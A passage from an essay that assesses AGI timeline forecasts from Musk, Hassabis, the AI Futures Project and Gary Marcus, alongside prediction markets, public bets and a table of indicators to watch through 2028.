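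Musk's claim deserves more credit than it gets, because one clear failure at a digital task in January 2028 would refute it. But his record of shifting dates makes it less credible. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. After his 2025 date for AI smarter than any person had passed, he told an audience at Davos in January 2026 to expect it by the end of that year, according to Exame. Jin (2026) reports in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* that three weeks after naming the end of 2027, Musk extended the date to 2028.

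Hassabis told his Davos audience that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term or for commercial gain", and his definition is hard to meet. But his predicted date has changed quickly. Marcus quotes his forecast at Stanford, a few months before the October interview, as "2030 plus or minus a year". Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents. Without a probability or a calculation, we can't tell whether that progress justified so large a revision.

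The AI Futures Project has made a real forecast by almost any standard, though it may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, and they ask for corrections. They also describe their milestone in two ways, as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The second is harder to reach, because an AI could replace every office worker and still write worse novels than the best novelists. The group wants companies to pause, so an early date helps its cause, much as it helps a company raise money.

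### The same standard for sceptics

Marcus would probably have written "not this decade" whether AI had a good year or a bad one, just as an executive would have said "soon". If so, his statement, like the executive's, has a likelihood ratio near 1. His readers expect scepticism from him, and abandoning it would embarrass him. His record is mixed, since he was right about Musk's date of 2025 but wrong about Eric Schmidt's forecast for mathematics.

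Marcus's list of ten tasks is more informative than his date. On 2 September 2026, he wrote that the number AI had solved looked to be "approximately zero". Days later, after Astra's release, he raised the number to one or two. The revision was small, but it went against his own position, and he could make it only because he had written the list in 2024.

The essayist Freddie deBoer wants to avoid forecasts altogether. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, his rule is "prove, don't predict", and he will take extreme claims about AI seriously once someone can show him effects that are already happening. This rule protects well against hype, but it would also prevent anyone from preparing for a change before it happened. "Nothing much will change" is also a prediction, as deBoer accepted when he offered to bet on it.

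### Ledgers

The AI Forecast Ledger records well-known predictions and states what would count as success or failure for each. Two AI models check each verdict without seeing each other's answers, and the site keeps a public history of changes. In June 2026 it withdrew its verdict on Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast until it had better evidence, then restored it a week later. One of the checkers is Grok, which belongs to Musk, whose own predictions the ledger grades. The ledger also tracks a sceptic, Yann LeCun, who put human-level AI about a decade away. It had only 11 predictions in September, which is too few to rank anyone.

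### What the markets are betting on

Metaculus collects forecasts without requiring money. Its question about the first general AI system has one of the strictest sets of rules, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies in a slightly older form. One unified system must

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio,
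- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large exam collection, and 90% on average,
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt,
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when someone connects it to suitable robotic hardware.

The median forecast on Metaculus's AGI question was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Interpolating between those dates gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The question requires robotics, which makes the median later than it would be for AGI that only does intellectual work. Metaculus also has a question about a "weakly general" system, which doesn't require robotics. Its median was September 2027, and forecasters gave slightly more than a 75% chance by the end of 2029.

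Some prediction markets pay out when a company announces that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* requires such an announcement from OpenAI, and in spring 2026 the price implied a 44% chance of one before 2030. Traders were estimating what OpenAI would say, and the company could settle the question with a press release. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* describes a similar Polymarket rule, under which an announcement by an "official representative" also counts. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether the personal opinion Greg Brockman gave at the Astra launch was an announcement. The market was also small, with 504 traders and $78,000 in total bets, so a few thousand dollars could have moved the price.

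People can now also ask AI for forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. An AI has no reputation or salary to protect, though the company that trained it does. No track record yet shows that its skill extends to AGI. A year earlier, AI did markedly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, and many of the important questions about AGI are conditional.

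### Public bets

Marcus has been trying to get Musk to bet since 2022, when *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029. Musk has not accepted that bet or the later offers of $1 million or more. He ignores challenges he could easily afford, so his silence is only weak evidence that he doubts his own dates.

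Miles Brundage did accept a bet with Gary Marcus. According to both men, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if AI can do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can do at least eight. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning, so accepting it suggests he is very confident. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so his acceptance is almost no evidence of how confident he is. But both promised to donate the money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

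DeBoer offered his bet to the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists some of the conditions for deBoer to win: on 14 February 2029, US unemployment must be no higher than 18% and at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 must be working or looking for work. Unemployment peaked at just under 15% during the Covid pandemic, so deBoer could win even if AGI had arrived the year before and caused a deep recession. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reports Alexander's reply that his median for AGI was in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered to take the same bet for 2036, so the two men agree more about 2029 than their public argument suggests.

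Sceptics have lost money too, or are about to. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus), Remmelt bet $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. To win, he needed two of three things to happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia earning less than $8.5 billion from data centres in a quarter. Anthropic took in more than 40 times its threshold in a single quarter, and Nvidia's latest quarterly figure was more than ten times its threshold. Remmelt deserves credit for choosing numbers that could prove him wrong. So does Vasco Grilo, who mostly regards AI as a normal technology. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, he bet that US unemployment in 2027 would stay below 8%, and he offers bets of up to $10,000 to others who expect AGI soon.

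People who expect AGI to cause a catastrophe don't expect to be around to collect on a bet. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, solves this by paying first. He gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Colburn expects to gain only if he puts the chance of the world ending by then at more than 50%. Long bets also tie up money for years, so *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* gave opponents the option of a series of two-year contracts.

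### What to watch for by the end of 2027 and 2028

The following observations would change the odds of AGI by the end of 2029. The time horizons extend METR's three-hour figure for April 2026, assuming it doubles every four months in the faster case and every seven months in the slower one. The other thresholds are judgments.

| What to check | End of 2027: raises the odds | End of 2027: lowers them | End of 2028: raises the odds | End of 2028: lowers them |
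|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 100 hours | About 20 hours | About 770 hours | About 70 hours |
| Remote Labor Index (15.8% in July 2026) | Above 50% | Below 25% | Above 80% | Below 50% |
| Jobs finished on *Continual Learning Exam* (23% in 2026) | Above 50% | Below 30% | Above 80% | Below 50% |
| AI research | Outsiders confirm that a leading company could rely on AI researchers alone | Outsiders find that AI has raised the pace less than twofold | AI runs most of the research at several companies | No company has an AI that can do research unaided |
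| Search for everyday intellectual tasks that the best model fails | Takes weeks | Takes minutes | Takes months | Takes a day |

METR will need longer tasks to measure the higher horizons. OpenAI's goal is automated AI research by March 2028, which gives the row on AI research a convenient date between the two checks. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the goal, he said the company might be quite wrong about the timing.

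Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If it is going to arrive by then, she thinks there is a 50% chance that outsiders will confirm research done entirely by AI by the end of 2027. If it isn't, she thinks that chance is 5%. If outsiders do confirm such research by that date, she should raise her forecast to 87%. If they don't, she should lower it only to 26%, because AGI could still arrive in time by a slower route.

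She shouldn't treat the rows as separate pieces of evidence. Three independent rows, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply her odds by 27. But if one better model raised the scores in all three, the combined ratio might be barely above 3.

Some deadlines that will attract attention are poor tests. If Musk's deadline passes at the end of 2027 without superhuman AI, people will learn little, since he usually misses. If Brundage wins his bet, that will be strong evidence of AGI, as both men agreed in advance, but a loss will be much weaker evidence against AGI because he can't win without an AI that does prize-winning work. The judges may also take months to decide.

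Forecasts like the AI Futures Project's assume that governments and companies won't deliberately slow AI development by much. If a public measure, such as a law or an announced pause, slowed it substantially before 2029, those forecasts would be untested. But a forecaster who blames a missed date on a slowdown that nobody else noticed should count the forecast as wrong.
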